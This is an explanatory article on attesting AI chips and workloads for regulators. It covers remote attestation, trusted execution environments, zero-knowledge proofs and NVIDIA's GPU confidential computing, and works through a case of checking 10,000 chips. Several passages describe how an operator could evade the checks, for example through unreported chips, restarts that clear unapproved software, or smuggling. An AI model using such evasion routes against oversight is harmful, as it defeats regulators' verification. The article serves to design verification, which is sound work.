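# Attesting properties of AI workloads without revealing their content

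## What an attestation is and what it is meant to hide

In computing, an attestation is a signed statement about a machine that someone elsewhere can check. It usually covers what the machine is and which software it runs. For example, a bank's server may refuse to transact with another computer until that computer produces one. Nvidia's data-centre AI chips now support attestation. It interests people who write rules for AI because a chip operator can use it to prove one narrow fact to an outsider, such as the version of the firmware (the low-level software that starts and controls a chip), without revealing what else the chips are doing.

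Regulators need facts of this kind but have few ways to get them. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps the industry uses to measure computing work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) compared the Act with a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, and Britain's voluntary testing arrangements. It found that all three jurisdictions relied on compute figures that developers reported themselves, and that none had an independent technical means of checking them. The problem is harder between states. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND, argues that governments may refuse to limit their own AI programmes if they cannot trust rivals to do the same.

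AI operators will not let inspectors examine their workloads directly, because doing so would expose confidential information. Anyone who can read a model's weights, the numbers adjusted during training, can copy the model. Training data may be secret or under licence, and customers' prompts are private. Baker and colleagues note that international verification has always had to avoid leaking security secrets and, to a lesser extent, trade secrets. They also warn that unrestrained verification could expose sensitive information and concentrate power, a concern also raised in the dispute over exceptional access to encrypted messages.

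### Prover, verifier and relying party

The usual vocabulary comes from *RFC 9334*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, an architecture document that the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops the internet's protocols, published in January 2023. It is an informational document, not an internet standard. It names the parties and what passes between them but does not specify protocols. An *attester*, typically a device, produces *evidence* about itself. A *verifier* compares the evidence with *reference values*, the readings it expects, and issues an *attestation result*. A *relying party* acts on that result, for example by admitting a laptop to a network or renewing an operator's licence.

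Writers on AI verification prefer an older word from cryptography, *prover*, for the party that makes a claim and must back it up. Baker and colleagues apply it to companies and governments. The attester is the chip, while the prover is the firm that owns the chip, keeps it in its own building and may have good reason to tamper with it. Much of the difficulty in later sections comes from this difference.

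Evidence can reach the verifier by two routes, which differ in whether the relying party handles it. Birkholz and colleagues compare the first to a passport. A citizen shows a birth certificate to the passport office, receives a passport and presents it at the border, where the immigration officer never sees the birth certificate. Similarly, the attester sends its evidence to the verifier, gets back a result and gives that result to any relying party that wants it. The second route resembles a job application, in which the employer checks the applicant's claims with former employers. The relying party receives the evidence and forwards it to the verifier, so a regulator acting as the relying party could read details of the machines that it had no need to know.

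One organisation may fill several roles. A chip vendor typically vouches for the keys in its devices and publishes the reference values, and it may also run the verifying service.

### Hashes, signatures, certificates, nonces and commitments

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short value of fixed length. This value serves as a fingerprint that is easy to compare but can't be used to reconstruct the file. NIST, the US standards institute, requires that it be infeasible to find an input that produces a chosen value, or two different inputs that produce the same value. The widely used function SHA-256 produces 32 bytes whether the input is a one-line email or two terabytes of model weights. When hardware records the hash of its firmware, software or settings, engineers call the result a *measurement*.

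Only the holder of a private key can produce a digital signature with it, but anybody with the matching public key can check the signature. Altering the signed data makes the signature invalid. According to NIST's glossary entry for *digital signature*, a signature proves where the data came from and that they are unaltered, and it prevents the signer from later disowning the message. A certificate is a signed statement that a given public key belongs to a given person or device.

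A signature alone does not stop a prover from sending last year's report again. The verifier therefore sends a *nonce*, a fresh random number, and the chip includes it in what it signs. A used-car buyer might similarly ask for a photograph of the car with today's newspaper on the bonnet. Birkholz and colleagues point out that a matching nonce shows that the chip signed after the verifier asked, but the signed values may be much older. For example, a chip can sign today a measurement that it took when it started up weeks ago.

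A *commitment* fixes a value now and keeps it hidden, like a bid in a sealed envelope. One common construction publishes the hash of the value *m* joined to a long random number *r*, *c* = H(*m* ‖ *r*). To open the commitment, the prover reveals *m* and *r*, and anyone can recompute *c*. If the hash did not include *r*, a verifier could work out a whole-number test score between 0 and 100 by hashing all 101 possibilities and seeing which one matched. A verifier could identify a model with publicly downloadable weights from a plain hash in the same way.

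The Trusted Computing Group, an industry standards body, describes basic remote attestation in *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026). A device has a built-in key pair and a vendor's certificate for it. The device signs claims about itself and sends them with the certificate to a verifier, which checks them against a policy. A nonce, a value used only once, prevents old claims from being replayed. The verifier receives mostly hashes, and the group concedes that a software hash is meaningful only when tied to something like an audit of that software.

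### Trusted execution environments

On an ordinary computer, whoever controls the lowest layers of software can read and change everything that runs above them. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of the processor that shields the code and data inside it, even from the machine's operating system and administrator. Most mobile phones have one and use it to protect data such as the stored template of the owner's face. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) lists two main properties of a TEE: isolation, and remote attestation, which lets someone elsewhere check signed evidence that ties an output to the program that produced it. Running workloads this way is called *confidential computing*.

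The combination suits a regulator who wants the result of a calculation without its inputs. In *Attestable Audits* (2025), the TEE loads a test program, test data and an AI model's weights, then runs the test. It publishes the score with a proof that binds the score to the hashes of all three. A reader learns that these exact weights got this score on this test, without seeing the weights.

How far to trust the result depends on who might attack the machine. Allen and colleagues stress that designers meant TEEs to withstand attacks through software, not attacks by someone with physical access. Current server TEEs encrypt their memory so that identical contents produce identical ciphertext, and the TEE.Fail attack exploits this with a device placed on the memory bus, the wiring between processor and memory. A cloud customer can tolerate this weakness because the customer mainly fears other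 people's software and relies on the cloud company to guard the building. A regulator cannot rely on that protection, because the party it is examining controls access to the building. Both must also trust the manufacturer, which could in principle issue valid credentials to a fake TEE.

Adoption is uneven. Nvidia's confidential mode for its H100 chip has been generally available since June 2024. Allen and colleagues list several smaller providers that sell AI services running inside TEEs, as well as a design paper from Anthropic. But *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of governance mechanisms for deployed models, reports that none of the four vendors whose interfaces it covers makes Nvidia's feature available to the people who call their models.

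### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In a textbook example, a prover has two balls, one red and one green, and a colour-blind friend suspects that they are identical. The friend hides the balls behind his back, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. The prover then says whether he swapped them, and they repeat the test twenty times. She is always right if the colours differ, but if the balls are identical she can only guess, and her chance of guessing right every time is 1 in 2²⁰, less than one in a million. Twenty correct answers therefore convince the friend that the balls differ, but he still can't tell which is red.

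The game has the three properties that define a zero-knowledge proof. *Completeness* means that if the statement is true and both sides follow the rules, the verifier accepts. *Soundness* means that if the statement is false, a cheating prover has only a negligible chance of convincing the verifier. *Zero knowledge* means that the verifier could have produced everything he saw without the prover. In the game, the friend knew when he had swapped the balls, so he could have written down all the correct answers without her.

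Modern systems compress the exchange into one short file that anyone can check. In the notation of Allen and colleagues, there is a public statement *x*, a private *witness* *w* and a relation R, and the prover shows that it holds a *w* for which (*x*, *w*) satisfies R. Suppose a developer has published a commitment *c* to its weights θ, made with the random number *r*. To prove a test result, it would let *x* consist of *c*, the test and a threshold τ, and let *w* consist of θ and *r*. The relation holds when *c* is the commitment to θ made with *r* and the model with weights θ scores below τ on the test. The verifier learns only that the relation holds. Anyone judging a product should check whether its proofs hide the witness, since Allen and colleagues complain that the label "zk" is often given to proofs that are short but hide nothing.

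The security of a zero-knowledge proof rests on mathematics alone, so nobody has to trust a chip vendor, but the proof takes a lot of computing time. Allen and colleagues cite proving times of around a minute for networks with some 18 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, whereas a TEE slowed a language model of 8 billion parameters by less than 7%. Even with faster provers, a zero-knowledge proof could not establish which country a chip is in, because it only concerns a calculation, and no calculation on a model's weights can reveal the chip's location.

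### The running case

Suppose that a company operates 10,000 AI chips and must satisfy a regulator on four points:

- (a) the chips are genuine and run approved firmware;
- (b) they are in a permitted country;
- (c) a given model, when tested, scored below a danger threshold;
- (d) the model's training run used only the declared data and compute.

The company is the prover, and it will not hand over weights, data or customers' prompts. The regulator is the relying party. The verifier could be the regulator itself, the chip vendor or a neutral body, and the choice matters a good deal. The scale is also realistic for international agreements, since Baker and colleagues define large-scale AI activity as thousands of high-end chips working for several months.

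Fact (a) is closest to what attestation already does: 10,000 chips sign their measurements, and the verifier checks them against the vendor's certificates and reference values. Fact (b) matters most for export controls. Ansari observes that these controls depend on someone detecting chips diverted through third countries but provide no way to do so. A signature doesn't show where it was made, so proof of location has to come from something else, such as the time a signal takes to reach the chip and return. Ansari rates such timing checks as achievable in the near term. In the same survey, Ansari lists TEE attestation of AI workloads, at the strength a regulator would need, as still requiring research, along with proofs of how a model was trained.

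In (c), the attestation is about a model rather than a chip. The regulator has to know that the test was run honestly and that the company goes on to use the same weights that were tested.

Fact (d) is the hardest of the four to attest, because "only" makes it a claim that nothing else happened. Baker and colleagues split the task into checking that the declared uses of compute were as described and checking that there were no undeclared ones. For the second, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes that the verifier capture, hash and timestamp all traffic into and out of the data centre. The prover must later show, on request, that its declared workloads account for that traffic. This covers only the cluster that the verifier is watching. Signatures from the 10,000 known chips cannot rule out another thousand in a building that the regulator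 does not know about, and Baker and colleagues treat the search for hidden data centres as a separate problem.

### Hiding the content, the metadata and the asker

An attestation scheme can be private in three senses, and it can satisfy one without satisfying the others.

Hiding the *content* means keeping weights, data, code and prompts from the verifier. TEEs and zero-knowledge proofs are used for this, and most of the literature is about it.

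The *metadata* is everything that an attestation discloses besides the claim, including device identifiers, software versions, and the size, timing and frequency of reports. In the running case, the regulator asks whether the firmware is on the approved list and may receive 10,000 serial numbers and the exact firmware version on each chip along with the answer. Birkholz and colleagues note that an attacker who learns that a device runs a weak version of its firmware can target it more effectively. Encrypting the reports in transit hides them from eavesdroppers but not from the verifier, who has to read them. Operating data can disclose still more. Ansari reports classifiers that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy from signals such as power draw, network traffic and processor utilisation, without examining what the machines were computing. The operators in that work were cooperating,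 and researchers have not systematically tested the method against an operator who disguises the workload.

Hiding *who is asking* protects the party requesting the attestation, such as a regulator. If the regulator forwards evidence to a verification service run by the chip vendor, the vendor can see which chips the regulator is checking and when. The passport route avoids this because the operator fetches the result, so the vendor need not learn who reads it, although the operator still knows. Hiding the regulator's identity from the operator as well would weaken the operator's own protection, because Birkholz and colleagues expect an attester with sensitive evidence to make the verifier identify itself before the attester shares that evidence.

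Direct Anonymous Attestation, which Birkholz and colleagues mention, does not solve this problem because it hides which device answers, not the content of the workload. The verifier learns that a reply came from one of a large set of genuine devices, but not which one. That could be too much privacy for fact (a), because without a further check a single genuine chip could answer 10,000 times.

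## Writing a claim that can be certified

The four facts in the running case are in a regulator's language, and no chip can sign them until words such as "approved", "danger" and "only" are restated as things a machine can measure or compute. Baker and colleagues restate nine hypothetical rules as rules on models, data and code. For instance, an agreement to halt work on a risky model could forbid any new model that performs better and has a suspect training history, and also forbid any new output from the risky model. They warn that a limit on training operations or on a test score may not capture the policy aim, such as preventing harmful capabilities. The policy could then fail even if a verifier correctly confirmed that the limit was met.

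### The parts of a claim

A claim needs to specify a subject, a condition and a time period. Anyone who relies on it should also know which adversary the evidence can withstand, and what learning that the claim is true reveals about the workload.

The subject of a claim may be a chip, a cluster, a model or a training run, and it needs an identifier that the prover can't move to something else. An attestation key identifies a chip, a hash of the weights identifies a model, and a commitment to the training transcript identifies a run. The transcript records the run's data order, settings, code and saved weights. A cluster has no identifier of its own, so the claim has to list its chips. Models are the hardest to identify. Changing a single weight produces a new hash, and Ansari cites work by Jones on how hard it is to say what counts as a distinct model when developers keep refining prototypes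 or combine several systems.

The condition must be either true or false, for example that a measurement is on a list or that a number is below a threshold. Suppose the condition is that a model's training took fewer than 10²⁵ operations. Ansari reports a loophole that Pistillo and Villalobos identified. A developer trains a large "teacher" model above the threshold, never releases it, and uses it to train a smaller model that stays below. The claim about the smaller model would be true, so the condition would have to count the teacher's operations too to close the loophole.

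Choosing the period is hard because a report describes a single moment. According to NVIDIA's engineering article *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, attestation is typically a one-time event at startup. A chip that passed on 1 March could restart with other software on 2 March and return to the approved version before the next check. A claim about the whole month therefore needs reports at times the prover can't predict, or hardware that records every restart. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, proposes regular check-ins, with a chip losing some of its capabilities if it misses one.

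Ansari distinguishes three tiers of adversary. Commercial firms mostly attack software. Well-funded non-state groups can also extract keys by measuring a chip's power draw, or disturb its voltage to corrupt a check. States can open chips and edit their circuits in a laboratory, but only a few at a time, so a backdoor inserted at the factory is the more serious threat. Evidence that is good enough against a firm may be worthless against a state. *Beyond Training* also separates attackers by role: developer, deployer, user or fine-tuner (someone who trains a finished model further). Of its twenty mechanisms, it found seventeen inadequate against a state-level deployer and none adequate. The company in the running case is also a deployer, though presumably without a state's resources.

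Even when a proof hides everything except the claim, the claim itself discloses information. A regulator who learns that a whole-number score between 0 and 100 is below 20 has ruled out 81 of the 101 possible values. If the approved list contains only one firmware version, a claim that the firmware is approved discloses the exact version. Baker and colleagues suggest limiting a test's output to "pass" or "fail", so each result can reveal little secret information. However, a verifier who can repeat the test with new thresholds can narrow down the score.

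### The running case rewritten

The versions below assume a company that controls its own building and would change its software to cheat, but does not open its chips.

> (a) On 1 March, the device holding each key on list L signed a reply that contained the regulator's nonce and a firmware measurement on list F.

Here "genuine" now means that the chip holds a key the vendor certified, which is also true of a chip that someone has modified without disturbing the key. "Approved" now means that the firmware's hash is on a list, even if the firmware has flaws. "Run" now refers to whatever the chip measured when it last started.

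> (b) On 1 March, the device holding each key on list L answered a challenge from a server in city C within 1 millisecond.

Light travels 300 km in a millisecond, so a device that replies to a server within that time is at most 150 km away. The test therefore replaces the claim that a chip is in the country with the claim that it is inside a circle around the server. If the circle crosses the border, chips outside the country can pass, and if it stays inside, chips near the border may fail. The new claim also gives the chip's rough location to a regulator that had asked only about the country.

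> (c) On 1 March, the model whose weights hash to *h* scored below 20 on version 3 of test T, with the prompts, tools and computing budget in file S.

This replaces "danger" with a score on one test. The claim should include the budget. *Beyond Training* explains that a model can do more when it is allowed to sample many answers or use tools. The claim also stops applying when somebody changes the weights. Gomes cites an experiment in which further training on as few as ten examples, costing less than $0.20, compromised a commercial model's safeguards.

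> (d) The run with transcript commitment *r* produced weights *h* from the data with commitment *D*. Between 1 January and 31 March, the chips on inventory I carried out no other training run larger than X operations.

A verifier can check the sentence about the declared run by replaying saved parts of the training, as Shavit proposed in 2023. The sentence about other runs needs the allowance X because measurements have errors, and the original "only" permitted no exceptions. Claims about the data need a similar allowance. Baker and colleagues expect their methods to work for a rule covering 90% of a frontier model's training data, but not necessarily for a rule covering all of it, because breaking the stricter rule could take very little compute. For example, a developer might secretly add a small set of prohibited biological sequences.

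### Completeness

An attestation covers only the devices that answer. Suppose the regulator challenges all 10,000 chips and 9,800 return valid reports.

The regulator can conclude that 9,800 devices with certified keys were working and reported approved firmware. It learns nothing about the other 200, which may be broken, switched off, sold or busy with an undeclared training run. It also cannot treat the 9,800 as a representative sample, since the company can decide which chips do not report. Random inspection avoids this problem. If 200 of the 10,000 chips had been altered and inspectors examined 300 drawn at random from the full list, their chance of missing every altered chip would be about 0.2%.

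It is possible to estimate how much the silent chips could do. If each sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, a plausible rate for an H100, then over 90 days (about 7.8 × 10⁶ seconds) they could perform:

200 × (4 × 10¹⁴) × (7.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 6 × 10²³ operations

At that rate they would need four years to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. But they could match the training of BLOOM, an openly released language model that took 5.8 × 10²³ operations, according to a figure in Ansari's survey. Ansari also notes that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute used in the original training. For a model trained with 10²⁵ operations, fine-tuning would therefore take the silent chips at most two weeks. The chips could easily turn the model tested in (c) into a different one, even though there are far too few of them to train its equal from scratch.

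The 9,800 chips that answered could also have done undeclared work. Claim (a) covers only their firmware, and at the same rate they could reach 10²⁵ operations in 30 days. To rule this out, the verifier has to account for the work they did, for example by comparing the declared work with power readings. If that accounting is uncertain by 5% of the chips' capacity, about 1.5 × 10²⁴ operations could go undetected over the quarter, more than twice what the chips that didn't answer could do. X in claim (d) therefore can't be lower than the sum of the two, about 2 × 10²⁴.

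Chips that were never on the list are another gap, and smuggling suggests how large it could be. Gomes cites a US Department of Justice case against a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. Baker and colleagues use a price of $30,000 per H100 in a cost estimate. At that price, the smuggled chips would number about 5,300, more than half the company's declared stock.

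The claim "no other training took place" requires a trusted inventory of chips, which can't come from the company alone. The vendor's shipping records are one possible source. Baker and colleagues propose checking the chain of custody of randomly sampled chips, meaning their location and owner from manufacture to destruction. Ansari considers a registry more practical for advanced chips than for ordinary goods because fewer than two dozen facilities could make such chips as of 2023. The inventory must also include older chips with no attestation feature, which Gomes expects to remain in use for years.

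Baker and colleagues argue that a verification scheme is only about as strong as its weakest check, because a cheating prover will choose the route with the lowest chance of detection. A prover might also combine a small violation on known chips with another on hidden ones, so they suggest leaving a buffer, such as setting each threshold at half the overall limit. With a limit of 10²⁵, the verifier would have to detect 5 × 10²⁴ undeclared operations on known chips and the same number on hidden chips. The X of 2 × 10²⁴ allows the first, but X does not cover hidden chips.

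Licensing would instead limit what silent chips can do. In one design that Ansari describes, a chip falls to 1% of its performance when its licence expires, so 200 unlicensed chips would do the work of two licensed ones. But whoever issues the licences could slow down everyone's chips, and Ansari judges that off-switches built into hardware still need research and development.

### How recent surveys grade these claims

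Ansari's hardware taxonomy and *Beyond Training* use the same four grades: currently deployable, near-term, requires R&D and speculative. Ansari wrote both, so they shouldn't count as independent opinions. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification without grading individual claims. They list selected unsolved problems for the three layers that use chips or external devices, and expect those layers to remain open to circumvention until researchers make substantial progress on the problems. Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews could start sooner, though it's unclear how effective they would be.

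The surveys differ most on claims about workloads. Ansari placed TEE attestation of AI workloads in the R&D category. Five months later, *Beyond Training* rated the same technique as near-term for inference (running a trained model), roughly two to three years away, and attributed the delay to vendors' product decisions rather than missing technology. Baker and colleagues point to open-source software that already produces limited signed workload certificates, but they doubt that the security features in current and next-generation AI chips will be robust. Gomes considers TEEs practical only for smaller models, because most implementations run on ordinary processors.

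Much of this disagreement is about the subject of the claim. An answer from one server is easier to attest than a training run across thousands of chips. The adversary matters too, and *Beyond Training* gives even its near-term mechanism only a partial rating against a state-level deployer. The grades are also imprecise. One step separates "near-term" from "requires R&D", and a second rater who re-graded seven of the paper's twenty mechanisms agreed on five and was one step more cautious on the other two.

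Confidential computing can now protect workloads spread over several GPUs, the processors used for most AI work. Ansari's statement that it did not yet do so, which relied on an earlier proposal for governance hardware, is out of date. NVIDIA's Protected PCIe mode places eight H100 or H200 GPUs and four switches in one confidential virtual machine, and its attestation measures both the GPUs and the switches. According to NVIDIA's *Trusted Computing Solutions Release Notes*, this mode leaves traffic between the GPUs unencrypted, which matters if the company under inspection can reach the wiring. The newer B200 and B300 systems encrypt those links, again for up to eight GPUs. Gomes's view that TEEs suit only smaller models also looks dated. NVIDIA ran a 397-billion-parameter model on B300 hardware and measured a throughput loss between 1% and 7.5%, although these are the vendor's own figures.

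Ansari's wider conclusion still holds for these eight-GPU systems. NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms* requires all the GPUs on a host to belong to one confidential virtual machine, so the server is the natural unit of attestation. The company's 10,000 chips would fill 1,250 servers, and a claim about one training run across all of them would have to link 1,250 sets of evidence.

The table matches the rewritten claims with methods that could support them. The grades are Ansari's unless the table names another source.

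| Claim | Method | Secret it protects | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Certified devices reported approved firmware | Remote attestation | Weights, data and prompts | Near-term on commercial hardware; requires R&D against a state |
| (b) Devices were within a set distance of a server | Signal delay | The workload and the exact site | Near-term in software |
| (c) Model *h* scored below the threshold | Test inside a TEE | Weights and test questions | Requires R&D |
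| (c) Model *h* scored below the threshold | Zero-knowledge proof | Weights | Requires R&D (*Beyond Training*) |
| (d) The declared run produced model *h* | Replay on a trusted cluster | Weights, data and code, if only the verdict leaves the cluster | Requires R&D |
| (d) Listed chips did no other large run | Power readings | The content of all workloads | Deployable for coarse detection; near-term for identifying AI work |
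| (d) No large cluster exists outside the inventory | Chip registry and inspections | The workload, but not sites or ownership | Registry near-term; inspections deployable |

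## Attesting a chip and the software on it

NVIDIA added attestation to its H100 chip so that a customer renting a GPU in someone else's data centre could check the GPU before sending it a confidential model. A regulator would use the same mechanism to check claim (a). NVIDIA has published few specifications for the mechanism, and most of the software is closed. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from IBM and Ohio State University, was the first detailed outside account. The researchers combined patents, talks and forum posts with experiments on the one open-source part, the kernel driver. They labelled their description as speculation where they could not observe a component.

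### From the fused key to the released secret

During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a different private key into one-time fuses on each GPU. According to NVIDIA, no software, firmware or host computer can read this key. NVIDIA also signs a device identity certificate for the matching public key, to show that the chip is a genuine NVIDIA product.

The GPU signs its reports with a second key, the attestation key. When the chip starts, code in read-only memory runs first, authenticates the next piece of firmware and measures certain security fuses. The chip derives the attestation key from these measurements and signs a certificate for it with the identity key. Since the attestation key depends on what the chip measured at startup, it may change after a firmware update. List L in claim (a) should therefore contain identity certificates, which stay the same for the life of the chip.

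The verifier first collects a chain of five certificates. The GPU supplies the attestation certificate and the device identity certificate. The driver, the host computer's software for operating the GPU, supplies the other three, ending with NVIDIA's root certificate. The verifier replaces this root with its own copy, because a tampered driver could supply a false one. It then checks the signatures and uses an online NVIDIA service to check whether NVIDIA has revoked any of the certificates.

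If the chain passes, the verifier requests a report over a fresh nonce, which the regulator should choose itself. Some NVIDIA equipment lets the requester omit the nonce. For example, NVIDIA's *Switch System Attestation View* explains that the management controller in a network switch generates a nonce if the requester doesn't supply one. A report made that way gives an outsider no evidence that it is recent.

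The GPU's report contains 64 records, each with the hash of one component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration. It also includes the versions of the driver and of the VBIOS, the firmware the GPU loads from its own flash memory. The verifier checks the report's signature, then uses the version numbers to fetch signed files of reference values, called reference integrity manifests, from NVIDIA. If any record doesn't match its reference value, the GPU is not in an expected state.

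This comparison is useful even though the GPU refuses to start firmware that NVIDIA has not signed. Gu and colleagues point out that signed firmware can have flaws, that NVIDIA may have withdrawn it, and that anyone who controls the host can change the GPU's security settings.

The verifier then puts its findings in a signed token. Intel (2026) published a sample token in the format used by NVIDIA's verification service, which receives data about every device it checks. For each GPU, the token contains the hardware model, a unique identifier, the driver and VBIOS versions, and the result of each check. It also records that secure boot is on and debugging is off. One true-or-false value summarises the result for all the GPUs in the request.

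Passing attestation usually gives a machine access to something it needs. In NVIDIA's reference design, the model arrives encrypted, and a server called a key broker releases the decryption key only after attestation succeeds. CENSUS's *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), a security company's test of machines on Google Cloud, compares this with letting the machine create its own key and seal it to the machine's measured state. A broker can withhold the key later, but the machine can't start work without reaching it. Sealing the key removes the need for a network connection, but then nobody outside the machine can revoke it.

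Withholding a key gives a regulator leverage only if someone other than the company holds it. The company in the running case owns the model and the machines, so its own key broker would be withholding the key from the company itself. Withholding a key could still protect something the regulator owns, such as a set of secret test questions.

### Why the processor has to cover the application

A GPU computes whatever the driver sends it, and the driver runs on the server's central processor (CPU). CENSUS found that the GPU measures the firmware that the driver loads into it, but not the driver itself. The token is therefore easy to misread, because it lists a driver version and a successful match with the driver's reference values. A tampered driver could load genuine firmware and then interfere with the encryption between the CPU and the GPU. The driver negotiates a master key for that encryption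 at startup, and the two sides derive their working keys from it. Gu and colleagues counted 44 working keys, as did CENSUS.

NVIDIA's design therefore places the driver and the application inside a confidential virtual machine. This is a simulated computer whose memory the CPU encrypts and shields from the rest of the host. Intel's version is called TDX and AMD's is called SEV-SNP. On Intel processors, one register holds a measurement of the firmware that starts the virtual machine, and four others record what happens afterwards. Software can add to these four registers but cannot overwrite them. To add a measurement *m*, the processor replaces the register's value *R* with

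*R*′ = H(*R* ‖ *m*)

so the final value depends on every measurement and on their order.

Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* explains that users can add measurements of their own programs to one of these registers, which is how application code gets into the evidence. Software that started earlier, rather than the processor, has to measure the application, so the verifier must first recognise that earlier software. For the GPU driver, Google recommends Secure Boot, a setting under which the virtual machine loads only GPU drivers signed by the distributor of its operating system.

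*Composite attestation* joins the evidence from the CPU and the GPU. CENSUS had to build the link by hand, because Intel's combined service did not yet work on Google Cloud. Its procedure ran as follows:

1. The client sends a nonce to a server program inside the virtual machine.
2. The program creates a key pair and a certificate. It obtains a report, signed under Intel's certificates, that contains the nonce and the hash of the new certificate.
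3. The client checks the signature and compares the measurements with the values it expects. It then opens an encrypted connection with the holder of that certificate, so it knows that it is communicating with the virtual machine it has just checked.
4. The program generates another nonce, has the GPU attested and returns the token.
5. The client checks the token against its policy and uploads the workload.

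In step 4, the program inside the virtual machine chooses the nonce, so the GPU's result is only as trustworthy as that program, which the client checked in step 3. Without this link, a company could pair a clean CPU report from one server with a clean GPU report from another.

Intel now offers composite attestation of a CPU and its GPUs in one request. Its service checks the CPU's evidence, forwards the GPU evidence to NVIDIA's service and includes NVIDIA's signed result in its own token. If NVIDIA's service is unavailable, Intel issues no token. Intel recommends this over attesting the GPU alone, because it does not regard a GPU by itself as a complete TEE. A request covers at most eight GPUs, so checking 10,000 GPUs once would take at least 1,250 requests.

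The verifier also needs reference values for the CPU's software, and it can't check all of them independently. CENSUS rebuilt the Intel program that signs the reports from its source code and got the same hash as the official version. It could not do the same for the TDX module, the Intel software that isolates the virtual machines, because Intel offered no way to reproduce it at the time. Google did not publish the source code of the firmware that starts its virtual machines. For these two components, a verifier could confirm only that the supplier had approved the hash.

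### What a passed check proves

The table shows what a verifier can conclude from each part of the composite evidence, assuming nobody has tampered with the hardware.

| Evidence | What a pass establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate chain | NVIDIA certified the device and has not revoked its certificate | Who owns the device and where it is |
| Firmware measurements | The GPU started with firmware on NVIDIA's list | Whether that firmware has flaws |
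| Security settings | Protected mode is on and debugging is off | What the GPU is computing |
| CPU measurements | The virtual machine started with known software | Anything that software loaded without measuring it |
| Nonce | The GPU signed the report after the request | What happened before the last startup, and what happens after the report |

A GPU that translates film subtitles and a GPU that trains a prohibited model can produce the same attestation results. The model's weights enter the GPU's memory after the check, and the GPU's measurements don't cover them. The attestation token also has no field for the job's purpose or customer.

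NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions*, a web page for customers, states that the technology "does not certify a workload by itself". To attest which model is running, the application has to hash the weights as it loads them and add the hash to the CPU's evidence.

Confidential computing is also meant to protect whoever runs the virtual machine from whoever owns the building, which is not the protection a regulator is looking for. In the running example, the company runs the virtual machine and owns the building. It can put any software it likes in it, and protected mode then hides that software from everyone else, including any monitoring the regulator has placed on the host. The regulator benefits only if it has approved the software whose measurements it expects to see. The same applies to NVIDIA's newer confidential bare metal option, in which an AI laboratory operates and verifies dedicated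 machines itself and does not have to trust the firm that houses them.

A failed check doesn't prove that anyone cheated. Google Cloud warns of a known fault in which GPU attestation reports a mismatch in one measurement. If a fault like this affected one chip in 200, the regulator would see 50 failures in a round of 10,000 chips. Google's workaround is to stop the virtual machine completely and start it again, but a company that had loaded unapproved software would do the same to remove it before a second attempt. A scheme should set in advance how soon a chip must pass after a failure, and treat repeated restarts as a reason to inspect.

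### How much protected mode hides and what it costs

Gu and colleagues tested protected mode on a server with eight H100s and AMD processors, assigning one GPU at a time to a virtual machine. They wrote a program that imitated a hostile host and read all 4.2 million fields in the GPU's control area. On an H100 in ordinary mode, 7.94% of the fields returned non-zero values, compared with 0.02% (1,042 fields) in protected mode. The researchers asked NVIDIA what those 1,042 fields were for.

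They also found that some information still reached the host. The driver encrypts the contents of GPU commands but leaves the headers readable, and the length of a command can reveal its type. The researchers timed 4,394 memory transfers and found that those of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer than small ones, so timing could reveal something about a transfer's size. They reported these weaknesses to NVIDIA. None of them would let an operator forge an attestation report, but they mean that protected mode reveals more than the token.

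The most recent figures on the slowdown still come from NVIDIA itself, which tested the 397-billion-parameter model Qwen 3.5 on its B300. It ran the test with 4 to 256 simultaneous requests and two prompt lengths.

| Prompt length | Loss of throughput | Average over the seven load levels |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 tokens | 2.0% to 7.5% | 4.9% |
| 8,192 tokens | 1.0% to 3.6% | 2.8% |

NVIDIA advertises up to 98% of unprotected performance, while the average over all 14 settings is about 96%. For the company in the running case, a 5% loss would equal the output of 500 chips.

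NVIDIA attributes the loss mainly to the extra work of encrypting and launching each job on the GPU, so the loss is greater with many small jobs than with a few large ones. Encrypted transfers between the CPU and the GPU can also be slower. NVIDIA lists the delay before the first word of an answer among the metrics it collected, but omits it from the results table. The test covered only inference. Training moves data between GPUs in a different pattern, and protecting that data could slow training more or less than it slows inference.

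### Several GPUs and whole racks

When Gu and colleagues published their analysis in July 2025, NVIDIA's software allowed only one protected H100 per virtual machine. NVIDIA's notes for an early Blackwell release describe the same limit for the B200, with no support for replacing the encryption keys during operation. Large models need many GPUs, so the one-GPU limits ruled out most of the workloads that interest regulators, but NVIDIA has since raised them.

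| Hardware | Largest protected group | Links between GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| H100, H200 | 8 GPUs, in Protected PCIe mode | Unencrypted |
| B200, B300 | 8 GPUs | Encrypted |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs | Encrypted |

NVIDIA announced Vera Rubin NVL72, a full rack of equipment, at CES in January 2026. According to VentureBeat, it encrypts every connection among its processors, and NVIDIA calls it the first rack-scale trusted execution environment. Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* reports that production has begun. The company's 10,000 chips would fill 139 of these racks instead of 1,250 servers, so a claim about one training run would have to link 139 sets of evidence and account for the traffic between racks. These descriptions come from NVIDIA or press reports, whereas the two independent studies tested single H100s.

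A rack that forms one protected group can still contain many parts that need separate attestation. The switch tray in NVIDIA's Blackwell-generation GB200 racks has five components with their own roots of trust: a management controller, a programmable chip, the CPU's startup firmware and two switches. A sixth component signs measurements of the software that starts the tray's operating system. A verifier has to collect and check six signed reports for this tray, which contains none of the rack's GPUs.

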